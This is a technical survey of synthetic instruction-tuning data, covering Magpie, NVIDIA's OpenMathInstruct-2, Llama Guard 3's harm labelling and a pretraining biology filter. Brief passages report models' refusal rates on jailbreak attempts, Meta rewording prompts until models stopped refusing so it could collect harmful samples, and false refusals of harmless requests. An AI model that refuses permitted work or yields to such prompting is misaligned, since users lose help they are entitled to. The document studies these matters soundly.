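The filter for Magpie-Pro kept requests of at least "average" clarity, removed repeats, and required a reward score above −12. It then kept the 300,000 examples with the longest answers. The fixed cut-off of −12 is questionable because, like Meta's top-quarter rule, it compares reward scores across requests. The filter for Magpie-Air avoided this problem by keeping an example only if the instruct model's answer scored higher than the Llama 3 base model's answer to the same request.

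Language models can favour text from their own family, so the team repeated the clarity and difficulty ratings for Magpie-Air with Qwen2 7B. Qwen's ratings were higher than Llama's, which suggests that Llama was not inflating the ratings of its own text. The team did not compare either model's ratings with human ratings.

Llama Guard 2 flagged 0.9% of Magpie-Air and 0.7% of Magpie-Pro as possibly harmful. Most of the flagged examples gave specialised advice, such as on medicine, law or money. The flagged share of Magpie-Air is still about 26,000 of its roughly three million examples, and none of the filter settings in the paper uses the safety label.

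### How the trained models scored

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Base on each dataset and compared the results with Meta's instruct model. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model, here GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. Because GPT-4 tends to pick longer answers, the length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 harder requests.

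| Training of Llama 3 8B Base | Examples | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, written by Llama 3 8B | 100,000 | 7.2% | 4.0% | – |
| Magpie-Air, unfiltered | 100,000 | 20.2% | 15.7% | – |
| WildChat, real conversations with ChatGPT | 652,000 | 14.6% | 8.7% | 48.8% |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300,000 | 22.7% | 14.9% | 52.2% |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
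| Magpie-Pro, filtered, then DPO | 400,000 | 50.1% | 35.7% | – |
| Meta's instruct model | Over 10 million | 22.9% | 20.6% | 71.7% |

The clearest result is the 13-point gap between Magpie and Self-Instruct. Both datasets had 100,000 examples from the same 8B model, so the gap comes from how the team prompted the model. The team found that the Self-Instruct requests mostly followed the patterns of the samples.

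The lead over Meta's model is much less certain, because the difference is only 2.2 points and each score has a standard deviation of about 1.3. When GPT-4 compared the two models directly, the Magpie-Pro model won 52.1% of the time after the correction for length, which is close to a tie. Meta's model was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard.

The 70B model that generated the 300,000 examples had already been trained on Meta's tuning data, and the student learned some of that training from its answers. It is therefore misleading to say that 300,000 examples matched 10 million.

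DPO improved the student's scores substantially. The 70B model wrote five answers to each of 100,000 requests, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers to each request as a preference pair. After training on these pairs, the student tied with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and scored well above Meta's model on both tests.

The Magpie-Pro model did worse than Meta's at maths, solving 47.9% of the GSM8K problems compared with 71.7%. The team blamed the small share of reasoning examples, and used system prompts to generate another 150,000 examples on maths, code and reasoning. Adding them raised the score to 63.1%, which closed nearly two thirds of the gap.

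Data from the larger 70B model gave better results than data from the 8B only after filtering. Without filtering, 300,000 examples from the 70B gave a win rate of 21.7%, compared with 22.0% for the same number from the 8B. Increasing the unfiltered 8B data from 300,000 to three million examples raised the win rate by only one point.

The choice of model to write the answers mattered more than Xu and colleagues suggest. When they replaced the answers in Magpie-Air with ones from Qwen2 7B Instruct, the win rate fell by a third, from 22.7% to 15.0%. They call this a slight loss and conclude that the method depends little on which model answers. Qwen may have written worse answers, or Llama's answers may have suited this student better because the 8B teacher and student began from the same weights. Hidden traits can also pass between models that share starting weights.

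### Safety, privacy and ethics

An appendix compares the Magpie-Pro model, without DPO, with Meta's instruct model on TrustLLM, a collection of tests of trustworthiness.

| Test | Meta's instruct model | Magpie-Pro model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses attempts to get round its safety training | 93% | 80% |
| Refuses requests for harmful help | 85% | 80% |
| Refuses harmless requests that look harmful (lower is better) | 54% | 52% |
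| Recognises stereotypes | 49% | 40% |
| Refuses to leak private information | 66% | 87% |
| Judges everyday behaviour (Social Chemistry 101) | 94% | 63% |
| Judges moral scenarios (ETHICS) | 65% | 69% |

The safety losses are to be expected, because the data contains very few harmful requests and so gives a student model little practice in refusing them. The result on privacy is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues also describe their model as better on ethics, but it improves on only some of the tests, and its 31-point loss on Social Chemistry 101 is far larger than any of the gains.

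### What GPT-4's preference measures

A win rate measures how often a particular judge prefers a model's answers to those of a particular reference model. It is useful for comparing the general helpfulness of chat models, because their prompts often have no single correct answer. It measures correctness poorly, because a judge may prefer a clear and friendly answer that contains a mistake. The Magpie-Pro model could therefore equal Meta's on AlpacaEval 2 while solving far fewer maths problems.

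The team's comparison of filters shows that answer length affects the plain win rate. Their standard filter, which favoured long answers, gave a plain win rate of 29.5%, while a stricter filter without a length rule gave 25.1%. When corrected for length, the two rates were almost equal, at 25.1% and 24.9% respectively.

The choice of judge also affects the result. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Base on the filtered Magpie-Pro data again and evaluated it with newer judges. The first row below shows the original result from Xu and colleagues.

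| Judge | Meta's model, length-controlled | Magpie-Pro, length-controlled | Meta's model, plain | Magpie-Pro, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.9% | 25.1% | 22.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 28.4% | 24.1% | 27.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.4% | 20.2% | 25.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 | 16.0% | 9.5% | 16.6% | 14.6% |

After adjusting for length, Meta's model scored higher than the Magpie model with all three newer judges, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5. The retraining may have changed the Magpie model slightly, but these judges scored the same two models, and the gap still ranged from 4 to 6 points. The claim that Magpie's data matches Meta's own tuning therefore holds for the original judge but not in general. Magpie's lead over the older public datasets is more secure. With GPT-4o as the judge, Magpie-Pro scored 24.1% and WildChat scored 14.8%.

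### Magpie-Ultra and other descendants

After Meta released Llama 3.1, other teams repeated the method with the 405B model. The data-tools company Argilla first made Magpie-Ultra-v0.1, a set of 50,000 conversations labeled raw in the project's dataset list, Magpie-Align. Hugging Face then produced a much larger Magpie-Ultra to train SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the 405B model ran at 8 bits and wrote a million conversations, each with three rounds of questions and answers. System prompts kept the mix of tasks balanced. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama Guard 3 filtered the requests for quality and safety, a reward model scored the conversations, and an embedding model helped remove near-duplicates. About 431,000 of the conversations went into SmolTalk, the full tuning dataset, making up 39% of its 1.1 million examples.

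Hugging Face compared the Magpie datasets by fine-tuning the SmolLM2 base model on each and testing the resulting models on IFEval and MT-Bench. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades two-round conversations from 1 to 10.

| Dataset | IFEval | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro, one round | 30.5 | 4.31 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
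| Magpie-Pro, two rounds | 31.7 | 5.40 | 20.6 | 7.8 |
| Magpie-Ultra, three rounds | 35.5 | 5.22 | 24.3 | 13.6 |
| Full SmolTalk | 46.7 | 5.49 | 43.8 | 18.6 |

Magpie-Ultra beat the one-round Magpie-Pro on all four tests, but some of that gain came from having several rounds rather than a larger generator. The two-round version of Magpie-Pro did slightly better than Magpie-Ultra on MT-Bench. Most of SmolTalk's strength in maths came from other datasets.

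Hugging Face also used the method with Qwen2.5 72B to generate 550,000 requests with detailed constraints. Only about 56,000 remained after it removed those with contradictory constraints or wrong answers. Discarding 90% of the output was practical because Magpie is inexpensive to run.

Other teams have scaled up the method or adapted it to new inputs. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) describes a coding model whose pretraining included about 163 billion tokens of Magpie-style data, over 100 times as many as in Magpie-Air. *LongMagpie* (2025) adapts the method to questions about long documents, and in *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026) a model receives an image and writes a question about it. Some researchers use only the labelling prompts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies them to existing preference datasets, and notes that the default annotators are still Llama 3 8B Instruct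 and Llama Guard 2. Newer generators often come from other model families, such as the DeepSeek and Qwen models that produced the Chinese version of SmolTalk in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025).

### Too many easy questions

The main complaint about Magpie's requests is that they are too simple. *In2x at WMT25 Translation Task* (2025) used Magpie and Self-Instruct to write requests in its target language, and found that many were too easy or lacked focus, and that some contradicted themselves or contained their own answers.

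Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of requests from 1 to 10. Magpie-Pro's requests averaged 2.65, in the range for elementary or slightly specialised knowledge. For their own dataset, PiKa, they had GPT-4o write requests from the point of view of specialists in fields such as medicine, law and engineering, and these averaged 7.39. Llama 3 8B Base had a length-controlled win rate of 32.8% when trained on 30,000 PiKa examples, compared with 24.1% when trained on 300,000 Magpie-Pro examples.

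PiKa's examples are not only harder than Magpie-Pro's. Their answers were also written by GPT-4o and average about 1,300 tokens, while whole Magpie-Pro examples average 478 before filtering. To isolate the effect of difficulty, the PiKa paper compares models trained on subsets of 10,000 PiKa examples at different levels of difficulty. The win rate rose from 21.9% for the easiest group to 24.4% for the middle group and 31.0% for the hardest. Magpie-Pro scored 15.4% in the same comparison, 6.5 points below the easiest group, so difficulty explains only part of its deficit. A stronger generator is evidently not enough without prompts that elicit good questions, since GPT-4o's requests were also easy without the specialist roles, at 3.11, and the resulting model scored 13.8%.

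Hugging Face removed the hard examples from Magpie-Ultra for its two smallest SmolLM2 models, which have 135 and 360 million parameters, because it judged those examples too difficult for models of that size.

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) compared Magpie's requests with ones written by people. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, they used open-weight models to write new answers to 454,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 405B answered both these requests and those in Magpie-Ultra-v0.1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.20 on MT-Bench when trained on 49,052 examples with human requests, and 5.61 when trained on the same number with Magpie's.

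Ma and colleagues attribute the gap entirely to the requests, but they had used a Llama model to pick the best-scoring ninth of their own examples, while the Magpie set was unfiltered. Their comparison with Google's Gemma 2 27B is fairer, because both datasets had been cut to the best 200,000 examples from roughly half a million. The human requests gave the higher score there too, 6.50 against 5.82. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, which did better with a Magpie dataset, 6.85 against 6.49. Only the Magpie dataset contained two-round conversations, and its whole advantage came from the second round.

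## OpenMathInstruct-2: fourteen million maths solutions

Llama 3 8B learned little maths from Magpie's general requests, and even with extra reasoning examples it remained behind Meta's own instruct model. *OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger NVIDIA project on maths alone. Llama 3.1 405B Instruct wrote 14 million solutions to about 607,000 questions, 592,000 of which it had also written. The team also ran controlled experiments on what makes such data useful, which are still of interest although newer models have long overtaken the paper's scores.

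NVIDIA's earlier dataset, *OpenMathInstruct-1* (Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues, 2024), had 1.8 million solutions generated by Mistral's Mixtral. It covered only the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, and had too few solutions to the harder ones. Many rival datasets relied on GPT models and came with restrictive licences. The 405B model was a much stronger teacher than Mixtral, and NVIDIA could publish its output for commercial use.

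### Known answers and majority votes

| Source of the questions | Questions | Solutions | Check on the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set | 7,400 | 0.46 million | Known answer |
| MATH training set | 7,400 | 2.46 million | Known answer |
| New, modelled on GSM8K | 73,600 | 2.11 million | Majority vote |
| New, modelled on MATH | 519,100 | 8.94 million | Majority vote |

For the existing questions, the prompt showed Llama a few worked solutions and then a new question. The team sampled many solutions to each question and kept those that reached the known answer, about 330 per MATH question. A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. For example, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of 15 with two eight-sided dice. It listed two ways, 3 and 12, and 4 and 11, which are both impossible with eight-sided dice. There are also two real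 ways, 7 and 8, and 8 and 7, so the model still reached the correct answer of 2/64, or 1/32.

To get new questions, the team showed Llama existing questions paired with similar ones that people had written, then gave it another question and asked for a similar one. In one of the two prompts for MATH, they asked for a problem that needed a different approach, not just different numbers. They didn't ask for harder problems in any of the prompts.

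The new questions came without answers, so Llama solved each one 32 times at a temperature of 0.7, and the team treated the most common answer as correct. This works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 10 of the 32 solutions reach the right answer and the other 22 are spread fairly evenly over a dozen wrong ones, the right answer wins with less than a third of the votes.

Majority voting fails when many solutions make the same mistake. Suppose a snail at the bottom of a 10-metre well climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night. It gets out on day 8, because after seven nights it is at 7 metres and the next climb takes it to the top. A solution could wrongly give 10 days by dividing the well's depth by the net gain of 1 metre per day. If 16 solutions give 10 and 13 give 8, the pipeline keeps the 16 wrong solutions and discards the 13 correct ones.

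Voting over more solutions would make this worse, because a larger vote more reliably picks the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. If the model gives a tempting wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer wins the vote about 70% of the time with 32 solutions and 97% with 320.

The question can also be faulty. One published example asks for the factors of x⁶ − 20x³ − 30, which can't be factored using rational coefficients. The most common of 32 answers may be that the expression can't be factored, but it may also be an invented factorisation.

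The votes on harder questions were probably much closer. On average, 29 of the 32 solutions to each GSM8K-style question ended up in the dataset, but only 17 for each MATH-style question. Some of the rest were removed by the team's clean-up rules, which excluded solutions that were very long, were very short or contained wrong arithmetic.

An obvious precaution is to drop questions for which no answer is clearly the most common. The team tested this on an early batch of new questions by measuring the trained student model's accuracy.

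| Votes required for the winning answer | Examples left | Student's accuracy on MATH questions |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 381,000 | 50.1% |
| 8 of 32 | 339,000 | 49.2% |
| 16 of 32 | 254,000 | 44.4% |
| 24 of 32 | 160,000 | 42.0% |

The team therefore set no minimum. The stricter datasets were smaller, which could explain part of the drop, and they had probably lost the hardest questions, as happened with Meta's strict code judge. In this experiment, removing wrong majority answers this way did more harm than good, but the answers themselves may still be harmful.

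Voting has the same weakness in programming. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 150 synthetic coding tasks for which models had voted on the expected test outputs. The voted outputs were wrong for 12.7% of the tasks. Nearly all of these errors occurred because the task didn't specify the input and output format, so a simple rule could remove most of them once the manual check had revealed the cause.

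### Llama's trained style and how to avoid it

For the experiments, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B Base on solutions to 6,500 questions from the MATH training set and tested it on 1,000 others held back from the same set. Each result below is an average of four runs unless stated otherwise.

Llama 3.1 normally divides its solutions under headings such as "Step 1: Understand the constraints of the problem". The team wrote examples in a plainer format that goes straight to the mathematics. Student models trained on the plainer solutions scored 44.5%, compared with 40.6% for those trained on the same number of solutions in Llama's usual style.

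The plainer solutions averaged 237 tokens and Llama's usual ones 331. The paper describes the new format as 40% shorter, but it is 28% shorter (Llama's format is 40% longer). The new format also has no headings and restates the problem less often. Later maths datasets contain solutions of many thousands of tokens in which a model tries several approaches and checks its work, and student models learn a great deal from them. The result is therefore better evidence against padding than against long solutions in general.

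Even when the prompt included several worked examples in the plainer format, Llama wrote 57% of the solutions in its usual style. The team then removed the chat template, which marks the text as a user's message. The prompt now listed the examples, gave the new question, and ended with the words "My solution:" for the model to continue. The share in Llama's usual style fell to 0.1%.

For OpenMathInstruct-2, NVIDIA left the chat markers out of its prompts to avoid generating text like Llama's tuning data. Without the markers, even an instruct model behaves more like a base model and continues the pattern in the prompt. Magpie, by contrast, uses a chat marker to elicit text like the tuning data.

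Removing the template may not help with every model. For a later dataset, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, wanted solutions that ran Python code during the reasoning. Neither direct instructions nor worked examples got the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to produce them. The team suspected that heavy training on reasoning had tied the models to one format. They had to start from an instruct model with only light reasoning training, which used code on about half the problems, and then train better generators on its filtered output.

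### Comparing teachers on equal terms

A strong teacher solves more questions than a weak one, and it solves each of them more often. If a student learns more from the strong teacher, the cause could be better solutions or simply more of them. Toshniwal and colleagues separated the two with a control they call matching coverage. For each question q, they counted the usable solutions in both datasets, N₁(q) and N₂(q), and sampled the smaller number from each:

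N(q) = min( N₁(q), N₂(q) )

Here is how it would work with three questions.

| Question | Solutions from the 405B | Solutions from the 8B | Kept from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 13 | 10 |

Both datasets contain ten solutions, four to question A and six to question B. They exclude question C because only the 405B model solved it. The control therefore removes one of the strong teacher's main advantages, that it solves more questions, and any remaining difference comes from the solutions themselves.

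With coverage matched, the student model scored 37.9% when trained on solutions from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and 30.1% when trained on solutions from Llama 3.1 8B Base. The 8B model was also the student, so the experiment compares training on a strong teacher's solutions with training on its own. The teachers differ in post-training as well as size, so the 7.8-point gap doesn't measure the effect of size alone.

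The team suspected that the 8B reached right answers by bad reasoning, as in the dice example, more often than the 405B did. Automatic filters flagged 45–67% of the 8B's solutions as flawed, but only 6–12% of the 405B's. When the team removed the flagged solutions from the 8B's data, the student scored between 28.1% and 30.5%, compared with 29.8% before. These were single runs, and the filtered datasets were much smaller, which may have cancelled out a benefit. Still, flawed reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain the gap.

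Later work shows that the model that solves problems best doesn't always produce the best training data. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on data for reasoning models. A student model trained on maths solutions from QwQ-32B averaged 71.6 on maths tests, compared with 64.8 for one trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 was the stronger model on several benchmarks.

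Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, compared nine teachers using only questions that all nine had answered correctly. More accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students. Hu and colleagues got better results by estimating how much each correct solution would require the student to change, and choosing among those that required the least. A 7B student trained this way averaged 60.3 on six tests, compared with 56.8 for the next-best selection method. The larger teacher is probably still better when the gap is as wide as that between Llama's 8B and 405B models, but among strong teachers it is worth testing several on the actual student.

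### Students tolerated many wrong solutions

A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the team tried to remove flawed solutions. They used Llama 3.1 405B as a judge with two prompts, and an NVIDIA reward model that scored helpfulness and correctness from 0 to 4.

| Filter | Examples left | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128,000 | 43.6% |
| Judge, first prompt | 113,000 | 43.6% |
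| Judge, second prompt | 116,000 | 43.0% |
| Reward model, helpfulness at least 3 | 118,000 | 43.8% |
| Reward model, correctness at least 3 | 120,000 | 43.1% |

The filters removed 6–12% of the data and brought no meaningful gain. The team read 20 of the rejected solutions and found that only about 60% were wrong. The judge rejected one solution that correctly priced a pen at $1.05, given that the pen and its refill cost $1.10 together and the pen costs $1 more than the refill. It was right to reject a solution to a complicated puzzle about 1,000 switches. That solution included a statement that the problem was too difficult to solve by hand, followed by the correct answer, 650, which the model may have memorized.

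If the 60% holds generally, even the strictest filter removed only about 9,000 wrong solutions from 128,000, along with 6,000 good ones. That share is uncertain because it comes from only twenty solutions, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The unfiltered result also varied by 1.7 points between runs, enough to hide a small benefit from filtering.

The team got a clearer result by adding bad solutions on purpose. In one version they put back solutions that had reached the wrong answer, and in another they paired correct solutions with the wrong questions. Bad solutions made up 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the data. With 256,000 examples or more, up to 20% bad solutions did little or no harm, and student models did well even when 40% of the solutions belonged to other questions.

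Part of the reason is probably that students learn how often each continuation appears in the training data. Suppose that 80% of the solutions have 7 × 8 = 56 at some step and the rest have 54, 58 or 63. Training pushes the student towards a probability of about 0.8 for "56" and less than 0.1 for each of the others. The team tested its students by always taking the most probable token, so the student writes "56" despite the many mistakes in its training data. A wrong solution also contains many correct steps, and a solution shuffled to a different question is still good mathematics.

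Other teams also found that models can learn from flawed solutions. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of filtering maths solutions, and none beat discarding half of them at random. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 7B student trained only on reasoning with wrong final answers still improved from 30.7% to 43.8%, because it picked up useful ways of working through a problem. A 14B student did slightly better with correct solutions, scoring 53.5% when trained only on those and 50.3% when trained only on incorrect ones.

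### Why mistakes matter more without an answer key

Having a fifth of the solutions wrong may do more harm in other datasets than it did in NVIDIA's experiment, where the student also saw correct solutions to the same or similar questions. When a majority vote picks the wrong answer, every solution kept for that question has that answer. If Llama makes the snail mistake on every problem of that type, the student sees no correct examples to outweigh it. The team did not test errors of this kind separately.

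Labels that depend on judgement are more likely to have such errors. An annotator model that labels sarcasm as hostility will do so on thousands of comments, and sampling it 32 times per comment will mostly return the same label. Training the student model on more of this data then makes it assign higher probability to the wrong label.

Mathematics also has tests with known answers, so the team could see that the bad solutions had done little damage. If they had been training a model to give tactful advice, they would probably have needed another model to judge the results, and that judge might have shared the teacher model's faults.

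How much label errors matter also depends on what people use the labels for. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that preference pairs without a clear winner may be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test questions, because a test treats each label as correct. A researcher who counts labels and reports the total has the same problem. No later training step averages out the errors, and if they lean in one direction, they will bias the total.

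### New questions helped more than new solutions

Once a dataset has many solutions to each question, adding questions may help more than adding solutions. To test this, the team kept the number of examples at 256,000 and increased the number of different questions from 1,000 to 6,500, which reduced the solutions per question from about 256 to about 39. The student model's accuracy was 10.5 points higher with 6,500 questions than with 1,000, so the team had Llama write several hundred thousand new questions.

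Guha and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that 16 solutions per question worked about as well as one or four, and that taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing 16. But even NVIDIA's most varied dataset had 39 solutions per question, so they never tested the extreme repetition that hurt NVIDIA's student. Mixing sources also brought in worse questions, whereas NVIDIA drew all of its questions from MATH, so a variety of good questions can help even if mixing sources doesn't.

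### Keeping test questions out

A model that writes half a million questions in the style of MATH will sometimes reproduce one from the MATH test set, and training on that question would inflate the student model's score.

The usual check for test questions in training data looks for runs of identical words, so it can easily miss an accidental paraphrase. One MATH test question asks how many ways six people can sit around a table if Fred and Gwen insist on sitting opposite each other. Llama wrote a version with Alice and Bob in different words. The answer to both is 24, but a search for matching phrases would miss the copy.

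The team used LLM decontamination. For every new question, an embedding model found the five most similar questions in the test sets of GSM8K, MATH and two American school competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. Llama 3.1 405B then judged twice, once in each order, whether each pair was really the same question. If any of the ten judgements was positive, the team deleted the new question. This removed about 50,000 of the 569,000 questions modelled on MATH.

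The check was strict enough to remove some questions that weren't copies. One deleted question was how many triplets of real numbers a, b and c are the roots of x³ + ax² + bx + c = 0. The test question has nearly the same wording but specifies rational numbers, which changes the answer from four to three. Losing such a question makes little difference when there are half a million others.

The check was still not a complete safeguard. Omni-MATH, a test of 4,400 advanced competition problems, came out after training finished, and the team later found about 1.4% of its questions in the training data. The check also covered only NVIDIA's new questions, so it couldn't show whether Meta's pretraining data for Llama 3.1 8B already contained the tests.

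### The scores in 2024

NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 8B Base on all 14 million solutions. It trained Llama 3.1 70B Base on only 5 million to save compute. The scores below, from NVIDIA's project page, *OpenMathInstruct-2*, compare each model with Meta's instruct model of the same size.

| Test | Meta 8B | NVIDIA 8B | Meta 70B | NVIDIA 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
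| MATH | 51.9% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 71.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 9 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| AIME 2024 | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Omni-MATH | 12.7% | 22.0% | 19.0% | 23.1% |

The 8B model's gain of 15.9 points on MATH is far too large to be due to chance on a test of 5,000 questions, and the model nearly matched Meta's 70B. It gained 6.2 points on the easiest of the test's five difficulty levels and 15.7 to 18.5 points on the others. Accuracy was still rising when the training data reached 14 million examples. On AIME, a gain of one correct answer out of 30 is too small to be meaningful. The 8B model solved only three questions even with a majority vote over 256 answers to each.

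The 70B model gained much less, and on AIME it solved two fewer problems than Meta's 70B model. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that their solution format and data mixture may suit weaker models, because they made every choice by testing on the 8B model. The 70B also had less to learn from the 405B than the 8B did.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct already scored higher at the time, with 83.6% on MATH, though it started from a much stronger base model that had trained on over a trillion tokens of synthetic maths. By the end of 2025, *Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025) had used Qwen3-8B to answer every question on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 correctly, with access to Python and a majority vote over 16 attempts.

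### Later datasets chose other teachers

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, writes out long reasoning before it answers, and it quickly became the usual model for generating open maths data. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several collections of R1's solutions, ranging from 17,000 to 894,000 examples. NVIDIA used maths solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model even for *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), its family of reasoning models built on Llama.

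| Dataset | Date | Teachers for maths | Maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-1 | February 2024 | Mixtral | 1.8 million |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 million |
| OpenMathReasoning (Moshkov and colleagues) | April 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | 3.2 million |
| OpenThoughts3 (Guha and colleagues) | June 2025 | QwQ-32B | 850,000 |
| Nemotron-Math (Du and colleagues) | December 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI | 7.5 million |

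Researchers kept using majority voting after they replaced Llama with other teacher models. Moshkov and colleagues could not extract an answer from the original forum posts for about 65% of the problems in OpenMathReasoning, so for those they used the most common answer among the models' solutions. Du and colleagues also replaced an answer posted on a forum with the majority answer if none of 16 model solutions agreed with the posted one. They read some of these cases and found that the posted answers were usually garbled or incomplete.

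Llama's questions also stayed in use. Guha and colleagues tested 21 sources of maths questions, with DeepSeek-R1 writing all the solutions. The MATH-style questions from OpenMathInstruct-2 had the highest average maths score, 58.8, effectively tied with the human-written questions in the NuminaMath collection, at 58.5. Guha and colleagues made Llama's questions their only source for maths and had QwQ-32B write new solutions.

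## Llama Guard 3 and the labelling of harmful text

Researchers need harm labels, for example to remove dangerous text from training data or to measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Whether a message is harmful depends on a policy that someone has to write, so researchers cannot check these labels against known answers the way NVIDIA could check many of its maths solutions.

Meta released Llama Guard 3 alongside Llama 3.1 to label harmful text. It is the 8B base model, trained further as a safety classifier. It reads a request, or a request with its response, and writes "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it lists the categories of harm. The model card, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, defines 14 categories, such as violent crimes, hate and specialised advice. Thirteen come from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added one for abuse of tools that run code.

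The probability that Llama Guard 3 assigns to "unsafe" as its first token serves as a score. A user who wants to miss as little harmful text as possible can, for example, flag every text that scores above 0.2 and accept more false alarms.

### Labels from people and from Llama 3

To train Llama Guard 3, Meta started with the English data from the first Llama Guard, in which Llama 2 and Llama 3 had answered prompts from a public dataset. It then added conversations in other languages, written by both people and models. Instruct models usually refuse to write harmful answers, so Meta reworked its prompts until the model stopped refusing, and had Llama 3 label the answers. It also added harmless requests that models tend to refuse, to reduce false alarms.

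Both people and Llama 3 then cleaned the labels. Meta found that people and models had much more trouble labelling requests than responses. "How do I open a locked car?" could come from the owner or a thief, while a response can be judged by the information it provides. Human labels for requests were slightly better than Llama 3's, especially in borderline cases, but Meta reported that the full process, with repeated rounds of cleaning, was more accurate than either.

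Because Llama 3 supplied some of the labels, Llama Guard 3 is not an independent check on it.

### Violations prevented and harmless requests refused

Meta tested Llama Guard 3 as a filter around the 405B model. The table shows how the violation and false refusal rates for English changed, compared with the 405B model alone. A violation is a response that breaks the safety policy, and a false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request.

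| What Llama Guard 3 checks | Violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | −76% | +95% |
| Responses | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

These are relative changes, so if the 405B model alone wrongly refused 4% of harmless requests, it would refuse about 8% with both checks. Across the eight supported languages, using both checks prevented an average of 65% of violations, ranging from 48% in Italian to 86% in English.

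Checking responses prevented almost as many violations as checking requests and caused about a quarter as many extra refusals. This fits Meta's experience that requests are harder to label. Someone filtering generated conversations should probably check the responses first.

On Meta's internal test of English responses, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 94% and wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless responses. GPT-4, given the same categories in its prompt, scored 81% and wrongly flagged 15.2%. The comparison favours Llama Guard 3 because, as Meta acknowledges, a moderation model should do best on a test that follows its own policy.

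### Why most flagged items can be harmless

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 documents are harmful, and that a classifier detects 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful documents and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged documents are harmful, or about 15%. In general,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of harmful items, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. Precision falls quickly as harmful items become rarer, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

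| Share of items that are harmful | Precision with 90% recall, 5% false alarms | Precision with Llama Guard 3's rates on English responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 96% |
| 10% | 67% | 72% |
| 1% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2% |

Meta reports a precision of 94.7% for Llama Guard 3 on English responses. Combined with the model's recall of 93.1% and false-alarm rate of 4.0%, this implies that about 43% of the test items were harmful, a higher share than in almost any real corpus.

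The false-alarm rate also varies with the text. Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 8.1% of harmless responses in Meta's test, but it flagged under 1% of all the Magpie examples, so its false-alarm rate on those must have been below 1%. Researchers therefore need to estimate the rate on their own data by having people read random samples of the flagged and unflagged items.

For filtering a training set, 15% precision may be good enough. Deleting all 585 flagged documents leaves 10 harmful ones among 9,415, which cuts the harmful share from 1% to 0.11% but also removes 5% of the harmless text. A team with trillions of tokens can accept that loss. But a researcher who reports the flagged share as a finding would overstate how much of the text is harmful, because the classifier flags 5.85% of the documents when only 1% are harmful.

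### The biology filter in Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) removed text related to biological threats from pretraining data to find out whether a model that never learned such material would be harder to misuse. Experts had already sorted scientific papers into 24,453 that contained relevant knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. But a classifier trained only on these papers might fail on news articles or lecture notes.

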